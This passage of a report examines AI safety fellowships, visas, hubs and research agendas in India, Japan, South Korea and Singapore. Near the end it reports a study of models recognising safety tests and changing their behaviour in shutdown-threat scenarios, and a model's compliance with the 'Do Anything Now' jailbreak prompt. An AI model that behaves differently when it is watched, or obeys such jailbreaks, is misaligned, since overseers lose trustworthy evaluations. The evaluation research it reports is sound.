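MATS fellows who win an extension receive $7,680 a month for another six to twelve months, and MATS continues to pay for their computing. By Koskinen's figures, the stipend is more than twice what an average mid-career researcher earns in Japan. A fellow whose mentor agreed could do the extension from Tokyo and live well there.

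### What the entry rules mean in Bangalore, Tokyo and Seoul

For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic required fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and to be in one of those countries during the programme. An Indian graduate with the right work permit could therefore take part from Toronto, but nobody could do so remotely from Bangalore, Tokyo or Seoul. Anthropic did not sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for ordinary employees. An engineer in Bangalore can therefore ask it to sponsor a visa for a permanent job, but not for the fellowship, after which over 40 per cent of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer.

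MATS is open to the Bangalore engineer, but the timetable is tight. Applications for the winter 2027 round closed on 6 September, and MATS planned to send offers in early to mid-November for a start on 19 January. This leaves about ten weeks to get a J-1 visa and leave a job. Many Indian technology companies require two or three months' notice, so the engineer might have to resign before knowing whether they will get the visa.

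The J-1 visa also rules out attending part-time in Berkeley, which MATS sometimes allows, at 20 hours a week, for exceptional candidates with other commitments. If a fellow cannot get the American visa, MATS can probably offer a desk in London, but an Indian citizen would have to arrange the British visa alone. Japanese and South Korean citizens can usually visit Britain without a visa, but would still have to check that visitor rules allow a paid fellowship. The last option is to take part remotely, which depends mainly on the mentor.

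GovAI's rules are easier for someone who lives in Asia. It planned to give decisions in October for a January start, and it can sponsor the visa. Applicants must spend part of the visa wait in the country where they apply. Fellows also choose their own topic, with advice from a supervisor, so a Korean lawyer could spend the three months studying Korean AI law. At MATS and in Anthropic's fellowship, mentors usually propose the projects.

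Fellows who want a job afterwards have to deal with immigration rules again. American Immigration Council's *Practice Pointer* explains that some people who have held a J-1 visa must live in their home country for two years before they can get a work visa such as the H-1B or become permanent residents. The United States designed part of this rule to stop poorer countries from losing skilled people. That part applies to certain skills and countries on an official list, which Clemens, an economist, calls outdated. The government revised the list in late 2024 and removed India and South Korea; Japan was not on it. Indian fellows who want to stay in California therefore face one less obstacle, and India has lost a rule that would have brought some fellows home.

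Many American employers then have to enter the H-1B lottery. In the lotteries for the 2021 to 2024 fiscal years, about one in five registrations led to an approved petition, according to the Hoover Institution. Universities and some non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual cap. The exemption covers a few AI safety employers, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Singaporeans have a separate visa category with its own quota.

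MATS's newer Residency programme, which is for longer projects, deals with some of these problems. One track lasts two years. MATS lists visa constraints among the good reasons to apply for another, Bridge, and helps people who relocate. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in London, Berkeley or Washington. Applicants may use AI to improve their English if they disclose it, whereas the fellowship generally forbids this. The first Residents from the current round should start in early 2027, so it is too soon to know how many will come from Asia.

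### Why an 80 per cent success rate says nothing about Asia

In 2026 MATS advertised that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were "working directly in AI safety/security", and that a tenth had co-founded start-ups in the field. Its newer figure is 75 per cent of everyone who graduated before 2026. The added graduates had less time to find work, which may explain the drop. The programme's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 75 per cent for "alumni" without the cut-off date, so the figure appears to include people who have only just finished.

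None of these figures depends on where alumni live. If ten fellows came from India, the success rate would be the same whether all ten now worked in San Francisco or in Chennai. The rate could also stay the same if every Indian fellow left the field, as long as enough Americans stayed.

The MATS lists of employers are a little more informative. Its home page lists 28 companies, institutes and university groups that have taken on alumni, including Anthropic, Britain's AISI and Redwood Research. None has its headquarters in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India. According to another MATS notice, more than 200 alumni were at a group of organisations that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AISI. Most alumni with AI safety jobs probably work in the West, but most also came from the West, so these lists do not show how many Asian fellows went home. Alumni may also work away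 from their employer's headquarters. FAR.AI, which is on the home page list, now has an office in Singapore that it calls its Asia Centre of Excellence, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026).

MATS's surveys do not settle where its Asian alumni go, because MATS sorts respondents by type of employer, not by country. In 2024, 72 people answered, which MATS says was 46 per cent of alumni from the first four rounds, and 123 answered in 2025. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that the results are an upper bound. The employer results also look doubtful. Of 18 respondents from one cohort, 94 per cent supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone coded the answers wrongly.

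MATS also tracks applicants' education, and its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers gender and race. Race is a poor substitute for location, because a Californian with Indian parents and an engineer in Delhi may tick the same box. But MATS arranges visas and pays for flights, so it must know roughly where its fellows come from. It could publish how many come from each country and where they live now, without naming anyone.

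Anthropic is no more specific. It says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time. The 2026 rules required every fellow, including those from India or Japan, to be in one of three Western countries during the programme. Some fellows from India or Japan had probably emigrated years earlier, in which case the fellowship did not take them away from Asia.

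### Cases of people who left, stayed or came back

Individual careers show some of the possible routes, though people with public profiles are not a representative sample. Satvik Golechha worked on healthcare at Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, and on basic AI research at Microsoft. Golechha joined MATS in summer 2024 and now works at Britain's AISI, according to MATS's *Satvik Golechha*. This fits the recruitment reading, since someone with experience of a local problem learned interpretability abroad and took a job with a foreign government. But a researcher who had worked at Microsoft might well have left India without the fellowship.

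Jonathan Ng fits the seeding reading better, because he completed MATS and then tried to start the Singapore course. That course apparently never ran, so even an alumnus with a willing local host could not be sure of raising about $15,000 from Western donors.

AI Safety India's founder, Aditya Raj, did not have to move, because SPAR fellowships are remote. Remote programmes may lead to fewer jobs at well-known companies, but they let organisers stay in cities that have only one or two.

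Some alumni move to a third country. One graduate of IIIT Hyderabad finished an internship with a Berkeley research centre in June 2025 and began a doctorate in Abu Dhabi that August. The graduate has since given a guest lecture on the AI safety course in Hyderabad and mentored two SPAR projects. In a count of residents, this person would be a loss to India, although students there still benefit from the graduate's training.

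Fellowship alumni can also get funding from Asia. Subramanyam Sahoo, who won places on two AI safety and policy fellowships at Harvard in 2025, later received a $10,000 computing grant from AIM Intelligence, the South Korean security company. The grant is small, but it is a rare example of a company in one of the four countries funding a researcher with Western training. Sahoo also had a place at a start-up event in Bangalore in April 2026, though this is only weak evidence of where Sahoo lives.

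Miro Plueckebaum founded SASH, the region's best-funded hub, after being a product lead at the technology company ByteDance in Singapore and Beijing and working at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), a profile from a Singapore AI conference, mentions no fellowship. At the time, Plueckebaum was dividing the week between SASH and an institute in Oxford. Plueckebaum's example suggests that an experienced manager with contacts in both Singapore and Britain can start a hub without a research fellowship.

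This section includes no comparable cases from South Korea, or of Japanese fellows who returned to Japan. MATS's alumni pages list employers but not nationalities, so such people would be hard to find even if there were several.

### Trained researchers whom Japan could not keep

Japan also loses people who arrive from abroad. Koskinen knows a dozen or so who gave up after six months without funding, including graduates of MATS and ARENA. Koskinen thinks the true number is two to four times higher, or 24 to 48 people. If so, Japan has lost roughly one to two times as many independent researchers as it now has.

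The estimate is rough. It gives no dates, and Koskinen may know more of these people than the average member does, since newcomers tend to contact a group's organisers. But someone who worked alone for six months and gave up may never have met anyone from AI Safety Tokyo.

This loss differs from emigration, because a researcher who moves from Tokyo to Berkeley still works on AI safety and may later mentor people in Japan or send money back. Koskinen's contacts stopped working on AI safety, and some may still live in Tokyo with ordinary technology jobs. The donors who paid for their training didn't gain a researcher in either London or Japan.

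Employing all twelve for a year at Koskinen's rate of $60,000 each would have cost $720,000. Some may have had weak projects or found they disliked research, and donors would have been right not to fund them. But a fellowship in Berkeley offers most of its successful fellows up to a year of further pay, while people who had come through the same programmes had nothing comparable in Tokyo. A fund that paid for six months at a time could have kept the best of them while they looked for permanent work.

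Koskinen has also spoken to dozens of people who say they would rather work in Japan than in the United States or London if the route to funding were clearer. Fewer would probably accept a Japanese salary, but their stated preference is evidence against the assumption that everyone who trains in Berkeley wants to stay there.

### Whether people should have to move

The best argument for bringing people together, rather than having them work with a mentor in California over video calls, is that they meet future colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research in London, thinks the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says on the MATS home page that founders have to know and trust each other, and that months in the same place let them find people with similar plans.

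Answers to the 2025 alumni survey partly support him. When MATS asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Of these, connections probably depend most on being there in person, because a remote mentor can teach skills and write references, and a well-known programme looks the same on a CV wherever the fellow worked.

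Jobs are another reason to move. A fellow in Berkeley can have lunch with people who are hiring, and for someone from Seoul that may matter more than the research project.

The drawbacks mostly affect the fellows and the groups they leave. A three-month fellowship may require someone to leave a partner, friends and a job, and taking a post in another country afterwards means moving again. Holding the programme in the fellow's own country would reduce the visa problem, but someone from Delhi would still have to move for a fellowship in Bangalore.

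Small groups also have few people to spare. If one of the three teaching assistants on TARA's Tokyo course leaves for MATS, the other two must each teach 50% more students, or the course must shrink. Events can move away too. AI Safety Tokyo hosted the Technical AI Safety conference in 2024 and 2025, but Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and the company Noeon Research held it in Oxford in 2026. People in Japan who had met potential colleagues at the conference then had to fly to Britain to attend. Koskinen blames the move on Tokyo's lack of funding.

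A count of alumni who live abroad would include people who would have emigrated anyway. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* reports that 67 per cent of approved H-1B petitions in the lotteries for 2021 to 2024 were for people born in India. As with TARA, a fair test would compare applicants from the four countries who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. MATS already has the mentors' rankings and waiting lists needed to identify both groups. Fellows who took part remotely would be a useful third group, though they may differ from the others in family circumstances as well as location.

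Researchers should then follow everyone for at least five years, including those who leave the field. They would record where each person lives, whether they work on AI safety, who chose their research question and whether they have taught or founded anything at home. Checking only once could give the wrong answer. Jay Bailey, an Australian MATS alumnus, went home and won funding for a project with someone he had met on the programme, but later worked for Britain's AISI. A survey soon after the fellowship would have recorded his return but missed any later move.

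The main difficulty is finding enough participants. The study would need about 90 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 50 to 30 per cent in the share who live in their home country. MATS has had 631 participants in total, and fewer than 90 of them may be from these four countries. Several fellowships would have to combine their records and agree on the questions.

Funders would also need to compare costs. For each place in summer 2027, MATS lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, flights and staff. By Koskinen's figures, that would employ a researcher in Japan for almost nine months, not including computing. The fellowship might still be the better use of the money for a beginner who needs a mentor, but nine months in Tokyo may do more good for someone who has already completed a fellowship.

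## Fellowships, offices and workshops set up in Asia

Some organisers have tried to run fellowships in Asia, so that a researcher in Bangalore can find a mentor without moving to Berkeley or London. A pilot ran in India in 2024, and Singapore's first fellowship ended on 4 December 2026. FAR.AI has opened an office in Singapore and held a workshop in Seoul.

### A pilot in Bangalore

Axiom Futures launched its Summer Pilot Fellowship in June 2024, alongside its online careers course. Advanced university students and working professionals could apply. Fellows worked full-time in Bangalore for two months on technical projects, with mentors from what Axiom Futures called leading AI safety labs and institutions. They received a stipend, housing and space in a shared office.

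The fellowship also paid for a week in London. Axiom Futures invited people to meet its team at the London Initiative for Safe AI, where ARENA teaches, so the fellows probably spent part of the week there. The trip may have been their best chance to find a job, since they had spent the summer far from any large AI safety employer. But most fellows needed a British visa even though the fellowship was in India, and the trip introduced them to employers in London.

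This was consistent with the stated aim of helping top technical talent from India contribute to AI safety through their careers. An Indian fellow who joined a London laboratory would meet that aim as well as one who started a research group in Chennai.

The people Axiom Futures profiled had close ties to FAR.AI. Taufeeque, Axiom Futures' research manager, had graduated from IIT Bombay in 2022 and was also a research engineer at FAR.AI. Kellin Pelrine, a doctoral student in Canada who had co-founded a start-up, was a research adviser there. Another person had worked for energy and climate start-ups and planned to set up a research group that year. It is unclear whether the group started or was meant to be in India.

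Axiom Futures did not name a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 award to its parent, Impact Academy, may have covered some of the cost. No one appears to have published how many fellows took part, what they wrote or where they went next. This information would have helped evaluators and later organisers. When AI Safety India proposed its own in-person fellowship a year later, for example, results from Bangalore would have given donors some idea of what to expect.

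### Impact Academy's move away from India

By late 2024 Impact Academy was recruiting for a very different programme. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* invited people from any country with scientific or technical backgrounds to spend three to six months working in person at an established organisation. It named four partners: the University of California's Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR.AI, both in Berkeley, and the company Conjecture and Britain's AISI, both in London.

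Impact Academy covered fellows' salaries, living expenses and research costs. It also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Fellows who did well could expect a chance to stay on full-time.

Applications closed on 31 December. Selection took four to six weeks and fellows had to be available from February or March, according to Opportunities for Africans, a site that lists scholarships and fellowships. Someone who applied near the deadline might have had only a few weeks to get a visa. Impact Academy planned for this by offering fellows with visa delays a desk in a shared office in one of several other cities.

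Impact Academy does not appear to have explained why it replaced the Indian programme with a global one. If fellows in the Bangalore pilot needed foreign mentors and a trip to London to meet employers, it may have seemed simpler to place them with those employers from the start. A global programme would also have given partners a larger pool of candidates.

The global programme was probably the better offer for an individual fellow, because it was longer and could lead directly to a job. It was worse for India, because organisers in Bangalore would no longer gain experience of choosing fellows, matching them with mentors and supervising their research, and they would need that experience to run a fellowship without Impact Academy.

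Impact Academy later took the name SteadRise and moved further from its Indian work. SteadRise looks for "experienced talent" and aims to enable many hours of direct AI safety work, a goal that does not depend on where people work. In *Director of Programs*, a job advertisement, SteadRise offers £85,000 to £100,000 to lead programmes that move experienced professionals into the field. The salary is more than three times the full target budget of AI Safety India's introductory course. SteadRise prefers a director in London but would accept someone working remotely, so an Indian organiser could in principle do the job from Bangalore.

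In about two years, the organisation went from helping students and professionals in one country to helping experienced people anywhere. Neither Impact Academy nor SteadRise seems to have published how many people the global fellowship placed, or how many of them were Indian.

### The retreat in Ooty

Two Indian organisers, Aditya and Bhishma, also set up a much cheaper event, a week-long AI alignment retreat in June 2025 in Ooty, a hill town in southern India. They had held their first in June 2024. *Invitation to an IRL retreat on AI x-risks & post-rationality in Ooty* welcomed people without a technical background. The organisers received 25 applications, and each interviewed the applicants separately by video before they chose 15 people.

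The organisers' *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0* reports that each participant contributed about $35 for the week, with three meals a day. With 15 people, that comes to $525, or about a quarter of what Impact Academy would pay for one successful referral. The retreat probably cost more in total, because the organisers considered themselves lucky to have had the venue, and the $35 may not have covered its normal price or their own time.

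One organiser apparently had some Western support. Aditya Prasad, who seems to be the Aditya who helped organise the retreat, is an AI alignment coordinator for India. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, funds the role through a community-building grant. Prasad has also been raising money for a residency programme in India. If the grant covered part of Prasad's time in Ooty, a Western donor paid for an organiser who lived in India and could choose what to organise.

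Mornings began with optional meditation and yoga, but most participants slept in. During the day they built software with AI tools, gave short talks and debated how AI might go wrong. In a workshop on probability, they made forecasts, revised them as new evidence came in, and compared their accuracy. The organisers thought this worked better than abstract talks.

The participants produced software rather than research papers. They made a timer to stop people talking for too long, and a game in which players respond to AI-generated misinformation during an election. Aditya built a tool for translating novels from Chinese and other languages into English. Several projects were still active when the organisers wrote their review.

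Many participants worried most about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and social life. They compared this to the way smaller cultures are already losing their customs to English, the internet and fast food. The organisers wanted to work with local charities at future retreats so that participants could meet people who already had little power.

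The two organisers reported that beginners struggled to follow some discussions, while experienced participants had to sit through basic explanations. Sessions ran late, and several never took place. The organisers also wanted to join the discussions but had to deal with the logistics. They planned to test smaller events in Bangalore before holding a better retreat the following year.

### SASH as an office and a community

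SASH's community has a permanent place to meet, an office on Cross Street in Singapore's Chinatown, which gives SASH an advantage over the Ooty organisers. The training course that Ng proposed on Manifund depended on having such a place. Ng planned to recruit at SASH and bring graduates into its community so that they would stay involved.

SASH has also had its own legal entity since 29 December 2025, according to Scam.SG (2026), a site that compiles public company data. The site lists training courses as the main activity and shows four officers. SASH is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that non-profits in Singapore often use.

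Earlier in 2025, SASH had needed Impact Academy to receive a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its behalf. Registration does not make SASH a charity, so it may still need a sponsor for some grants. But it can now employ people and sign contracts in its own name, and it can apply for charity status if it wants to receive such grants directly.

SASH has also become more visible in the Singapore government's work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference in the city, lists one contributor affiliated with both SASH and an AI governance institute at Oxford. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Miro Plueckebaum, Samuel Boger and Wayne Tee from SASH, as well as Clement Neo, who is listed under both Neo Research and SASH. Neo had represented Apart Research, a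 foreign organisation, at SASH's launch party.

### The first Singapore fellowship

The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship began on 21 September 2026 and lasted eleven weeks. SASH designed it with advice from Ryan Kidd of MATS. Like MATS, it had weekly mentor meetings and research managers. Fellows could write a research paper, a policy brief or a blog post.

According to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, HeySuccess' copy of the programme's description, SASH wanted to train researchers who could make international cooperation on AI safety possible. Fellows would work with people from "the East and the West" and learn to turn technical findings into policy advice.

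The mentors SASH had confirmed by the summer reflected this. They came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the National University of Singapore (NUS), Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, FAR.AI, the technology company Lucid Computing and the *International AI Safety Report*. Three of these eight are Chinese, but only NUS is Singaporean.

This mix is the best reason to hold the fellowship in Singapore. Chinese citizens can visit for up to 30 days without a visa, and a researcher from Tsinghua may find it easier to meet American colleagues there than at a program like MATS in Berkeley. A fellowship that brings Chinese and Western researchers together could therefore be valuable even if few fellows came from Singapore or stayed there.

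SASH paid a stipend of 5,000 Singapore dollars a month (about US$3,800), plus housing and travel. The stipend was about three-quarters of what MATS paid per month in its autumn round, which ended on the same day as SASH. SASH also offered up to US$30,000 in computing for a project that needed it, while a MATS fellow's monthly computing allowance added up to about US$18,500 over ten weeks.

SASH asked for a record of strong technical research, so the fellowship was not for people who had just finished an introductory course. SASH expected fellows to move to Singapore for the full programme. It does not seem to have reserved places for residents of Singapore or neighbouring countries, although attending would have been easiest for local researchers.

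It is unclear who paid for the fellowship. SASH could have used some of its Survival and Flourishing Fund grant, but ten full stipends of about $9,500 each, plus the maximum computing budget for ten separate projects, would have cost about $395,000 before housing and flights, more than the whole $336,000 grant. Either SASH had another source of money or it had a small group of fellows, shared projects or modest computing needs.

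As of early December, there is no public list of the fellows or their countries, and no collection of their work. The fellowship ended only a day earlier, and research papers often take months to appear. The fellows' countries will matter as much as their papers, because if most came from Britain and the United States, the fellowship will have done more for international contacts than for the supply of researchers in Asia.

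### FAR.AI's office in Singapore

FAR.AI announced its Singapore office on 30 July 2026. Siao Si Looi of FAR.AI had already spoken in the city, at SASH's launch party. FAR.AI's chief growth officer, Edward Yee, said in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) that the organisation had spent some time building relationships with NUS and two government agencies, and wanted "long-term roots in the region".

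One of those agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is working with FAR.AI to test how persuasive chatbots are, and wants to know how they might affect vulnerable users. The other, the Cyber Security Agency, worked with FAR.AI on a discussion paper about securing AI agents, and they presented the paper at a conference in Singapore in 2025. At NUS, FAR.AI collaborates with Mohan Kankanhalli, who also contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

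Unlike a short fellowship, an office can offer permanent AI safety jobs in Asia. A graduate of TARA's Singapore course could apply to FAR.AI without moving abroad. FAR.AI has not said how many people work at the office, how many it hired locally or how much it plans to spend there, so the number of such jobs is unknown.

The government partnerships may also make the work more local. Singaporean officials have their own reasons to study chatbots and AI agents, and they can use the results. But FAR.AI's leaders can move staff or close the office if their priorities change. SASH has no foreign parent that could do this, although it would struggle if its main donors left.

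### One day in Seoul

FAR.AI's work in South Korea has been much briefer. It held the Seoul Alignment Workshop on 6 July 2026 to coincide with the ICML conference. Many of the nearly 200 attendees had probably come to Seoul for ICML anyway. This made it cheaper to attract well-known speakers, but it makes attendance a poor guide to the size of Korea's community. FAR.AI has not published how many attendees lived in South Korea.

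FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* names 26 speakers and moderators. Only one, Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea AISI, has a Korean affiliation. Three are from FAR.AI, including Pelrine, who had been involved in the Bangalore pilot, and three are from the Chinese organisations Alibaba, Fudan and Tsinghua. None is from an organisation based in Japan, Singapore or India. Some speakers may have been Korean or lived in Korea while working for a foreign employer, but the workshop gave visitors little exposure to Korean laboratories.

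Most of the talks were about problems that researchers face everywhere. Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that tests can underestimate a model if they don't give it enough time to think. Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI said that models now match the human experts who write biology tests. A Korean doctoral student could learn a lot from a day like this, and could meet people who might later hire or mentor them.

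Kim gave the one clearly Korean perspective, on a panel about regulation. He argued that governments should not decide which models need safety tests based only on how much computing power went into them. A small specialised model can do serious harm, and an ordinary one becomes more dangerous when a company gives it tools and lets it act alone. Kim wanted the rule to account for a model's abilities and independence, how many people use it, and how sensitive the setting is. The workshop let him put this case to British and European Union officials on the same panel.

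FAR.AI announced no course, grant or regular meeting in Korea to follow the workshop. It posted recordings on its YouTube channel and held its next event in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a local alignment group. Jesse Hoogland launched a new research organisation, Resolution, at the Seoul workshop, but the organisation has no evident connection with Korea. The government forum that followed had its own Korean organisers and did not depend on FAR.AI's return.

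### What remains in the country

*Field Notes from India #1*, a 2026 post, criticises the many proposals for retreats and meetings that followed the Delhi summit. Its author wants organisers to say what will continue their work "after the room empties", and thinks few of the proposals have an answer because events are cheap to hold and give people a feeling of progress. The best-known experts already meet each other several times a month, so another introduction would help them little.

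That criticism applies less to students and newcomers. Some of the 15 people in Ooty had no circle of colleagues to return to, and a researcher at a small Korean university may never have met anyone from OpenAI. One introduction could lead to years of work for them, but they would still need a group, a supervisor or a salary at home to make use of it.

| Programme | What remains locally | Who can decide to continue it |
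|---|---|---|
| Axiom Futures pilot, Bangalore | Perhaps some alumni; no known second round | Impact Academy, which chose a global programme |
| Impact Academy's global fellowship | Little by design, since partners were abroad | Impact Academy, now SteadRise |
| Ooty retreat | Friendships, software and notes for other organisers | The Indian organisers |
| SASH and its fellowship | An office, a registered company and experience of running a round | SASH, if it can raise the money |
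| FAR.AI's Singapore office | Some jobs and government partnerships | FAR.AI |
| Seoul Alignment Workshop | Contacts and, online, recorded talks | FAR.AI |

By this measure, Singapore has gained the most. SASH can use what it learned from the first fellowship to run a second, and its office will not close when the fellows leave. Returning researchers can also use the office. Someone who finished a fellowship in Bangalore in 2024 had no such office, at least once the programme's own space was no longer available.

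The Indian cases show that a programme's future in a country can depend on who makes the decisions. Axiom Futures offered its fellows much more than the Ooty organisers did, including stipends, established mentors and a trip to London. But its parent organisation could serve its mission equally well in another country, and it did. The Ooty organisers had little money and were close to burning out, but they wanted to stay in India and planned to try again.

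A foreign donor who wanted a programme to have a more lasting effect could also fund the months after it. For example, Axiom Futures could have kept one fellow in Bangalore for a year to finish a paper, supervise beginners and prepare a second round. FAR.AI could have paid a student at KAIST to organise monthly meetings for people who came to the workshop. Either would have added little to what the organisers had already spent on bringing people together, and would have shown whether anyone wanted to continue.

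Singapore's success could also draw researchers away from its neighbours. If a researcher from Bangalore completes SASH's fellowship and takes a job at FAR.AI's new office, India loses that researcher, even though Asia keeps someone who might have gone to California. Japan's groups have the same reason to worry, since Singapore now offers paid AI safety work in English and an existing community.

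## Whether local research agendas have formed

Courses, offices and fellowships can bring people into AI safety without giving them any say in what they study. Four questions help show whether a country has a local agenda: who chose the research question, who pays for the work, where the researchers live, and whether the work would continue if it lost one foreign funder.

A research question can be borrowed and still be a local choice. Researchers in Singapore who take up an idea from Oxford have made a choice if they did so because it suits Singapore, but not if they did so because no mentor or donor would support anything else. The two cases often look the same from outside, so the evidence on the first test is mostly circumstantial.

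### SASH's verification prototype

SASH, the Singapore hub, showed a prototype for verifying AI inference at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China in 2026, according to the Tokyo engineer who criticised Japan's lack of strategy. Inference means running a trained model, and verifying it means proving to an outsider which computations a data centre has carried out. If China and the United States agreed to ban certain uses of AI, for example, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own companies' secrets.

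*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley hosts on its website, describes one way to check what a data centre has run. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between machines. The operator of the data centre commits to a record of what it ran, which it cannot change later. An inspector then picks entries from the record at random, and computers with no outside connection run them again. If the results match, the operator probably ran the model it declared. The taps also make it harder to leave a computation out of the record, because they would copy traffic that matched no entry.

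Random sampling reduces the inspector's work. Suppose an operator uses a banned model for 1 per cent of its work. An inspector who reruns 300 random entries has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. If the operator cheats on only one entry in 10,000, that chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the inspector would need to rerun about 30,000 entries to restore it to 95 per cent. The same model can also give slightly different numbers on different chips, so the inspector has to allow some difference, and a clever operator might hide something within that allowance.

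The Singapore AI Safety Hub's (SASH's) prototype probably relies on a similar method. SASH's job advertisement for a Verification Lead lists work on algorithms for recomputing AI workloads, inference engineering and demonstrations. SASH also wants candidates who can analyse the security of verification designs and explain the trade-offs to policymakers. The successful candidate will help decide which technical ideas SASH pursues and may live in Singapore or Britain, so SASH's next verification questions could come from someone in Britain.

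### Why SASH chose verification

The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities from two international meetings in the city and was never meant as a national plan, although the Tokyo engineer points to it when presenting verification as Singapore's own strategic choice. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the 2025 edition as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. For the 2026 edition, the organisers started from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities, then asked participants from 13 countries for comments.

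Singapore's government convened the meetings and provided much of the staff. However, only three of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee have Singaporean affiliations, while five are from Chinese organisations and six from North American ones. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI in Beijing. Jaan Tallinn, who funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, is also listed as a contributor, with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, as his affiliation.

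*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports SASH's choice of subject. It recommends hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets, and treats this as useful for every kind of risk it covers. But it came out in July 2026, around the time SASH was showing its prototype, so SASH must have started work earlier. People from SASH also contributed to both editions, so they may have influenced the Consensus as much as it influenced them.

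State priorities explain less about local research agendas than they seem to. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, argued in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that the country cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and will concentrate on trust instead. In practice, the government has mostly helped companies check products before they use them. At the same meeting, Teo announced an accreditation programme for firms that test AI systems, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that in October the government announced the scheme alongside a guide to testing AI agents. A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot leaks patient records needs a good tester and has little use for a device that could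 monitor a treaty between superpowers.

The Western connection is easier to trace. According to SCAI, SASH's founder, Miro Plueckebaum, also worked at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025. The initiative published one of the reports that the 2026 Consensus cites on verifying agreements across borders, and another cited paper comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device for recording a data centre's traffic, describes AI verification as a research agenda that has "recently emerged". In May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop in the United States on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended and that recomputation was among the subjects.

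SASH therefore probably took the question from Oxford and the United States, but it had a good local reason to do so. Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a verification device that the other designed alone, and Singapore is one of the few places where researchers from both countries already meet. On the first test, the question counts as an imported idea that a local group chose to adopt.

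### Neo Research's audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Neo Research, founded by Clement Neo and Plueckebaum, grew out of SASH and tests models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Neo represented Apart Research at SASH's launch party and now runs Neo Research in Singapore, as we would expect if the seeding reading is right.

In 2026 Neo Research tested how often V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and several rival models realised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, a problem called evaluation awareness. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional story where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the scores.

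| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic, United States | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI, China | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu, China | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 17% |

An American model scored highest, despite the article's title. DeepSeek's low score is not good news either, because V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised the fictional scenario, and the researchers thought it was too weak a reasoner to act on this consistently. This also makes the percentages hard to interpret, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, in which case the result is still valid.

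DeepSeek V4 Pro also complied with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max did not. Neo Research estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind Anthropic's Mythos in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

This work has a stronger claim to be local than SASH's prototype does. The method came from San Francisco, but companies in Singapore can buy both American and Chinese models, and according to The Next Web, few independent groups test the Chinese ones. It is unclear who funds Neo Research. The new accreditation scheme could eventually bring it local customers and make it less dependent on donors, but those customers might prefer tests of their own chatbots to published audits of Chinese models.

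### Shiba AI Lab and the conference that left Tokyo

Shiba AI Lab, with about 35 researchers and almost no budget, does well on three of the four tests. Its members mostly live in Japan, no foreign donor could end its work by withdrawing, and nobody is paying them to study a particular subject. They have presented at ICML and ICLR, so reviewers outside Japan thought well of some of their work.

But being free to choose questions does not mean the lab has its own research agenda. Koskinen describes its approach only as "technical AI safety research", which could describe hundreds of groups elsewhere. Researchers who work in their spare time have reason to choose small projects they can finish in a few months, and extending a recent paper from a large Western lab is often the easiest way to find one. The lab has no foreign funders, so it would be more affected if ten of its members got busier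 jobs than if foreign funding dried up.

A long-term Japanese research programme would also need somewhere to present results and recruit people. The annual Technical AI Safety conference could have provided this if it had stayed in Tokyo.

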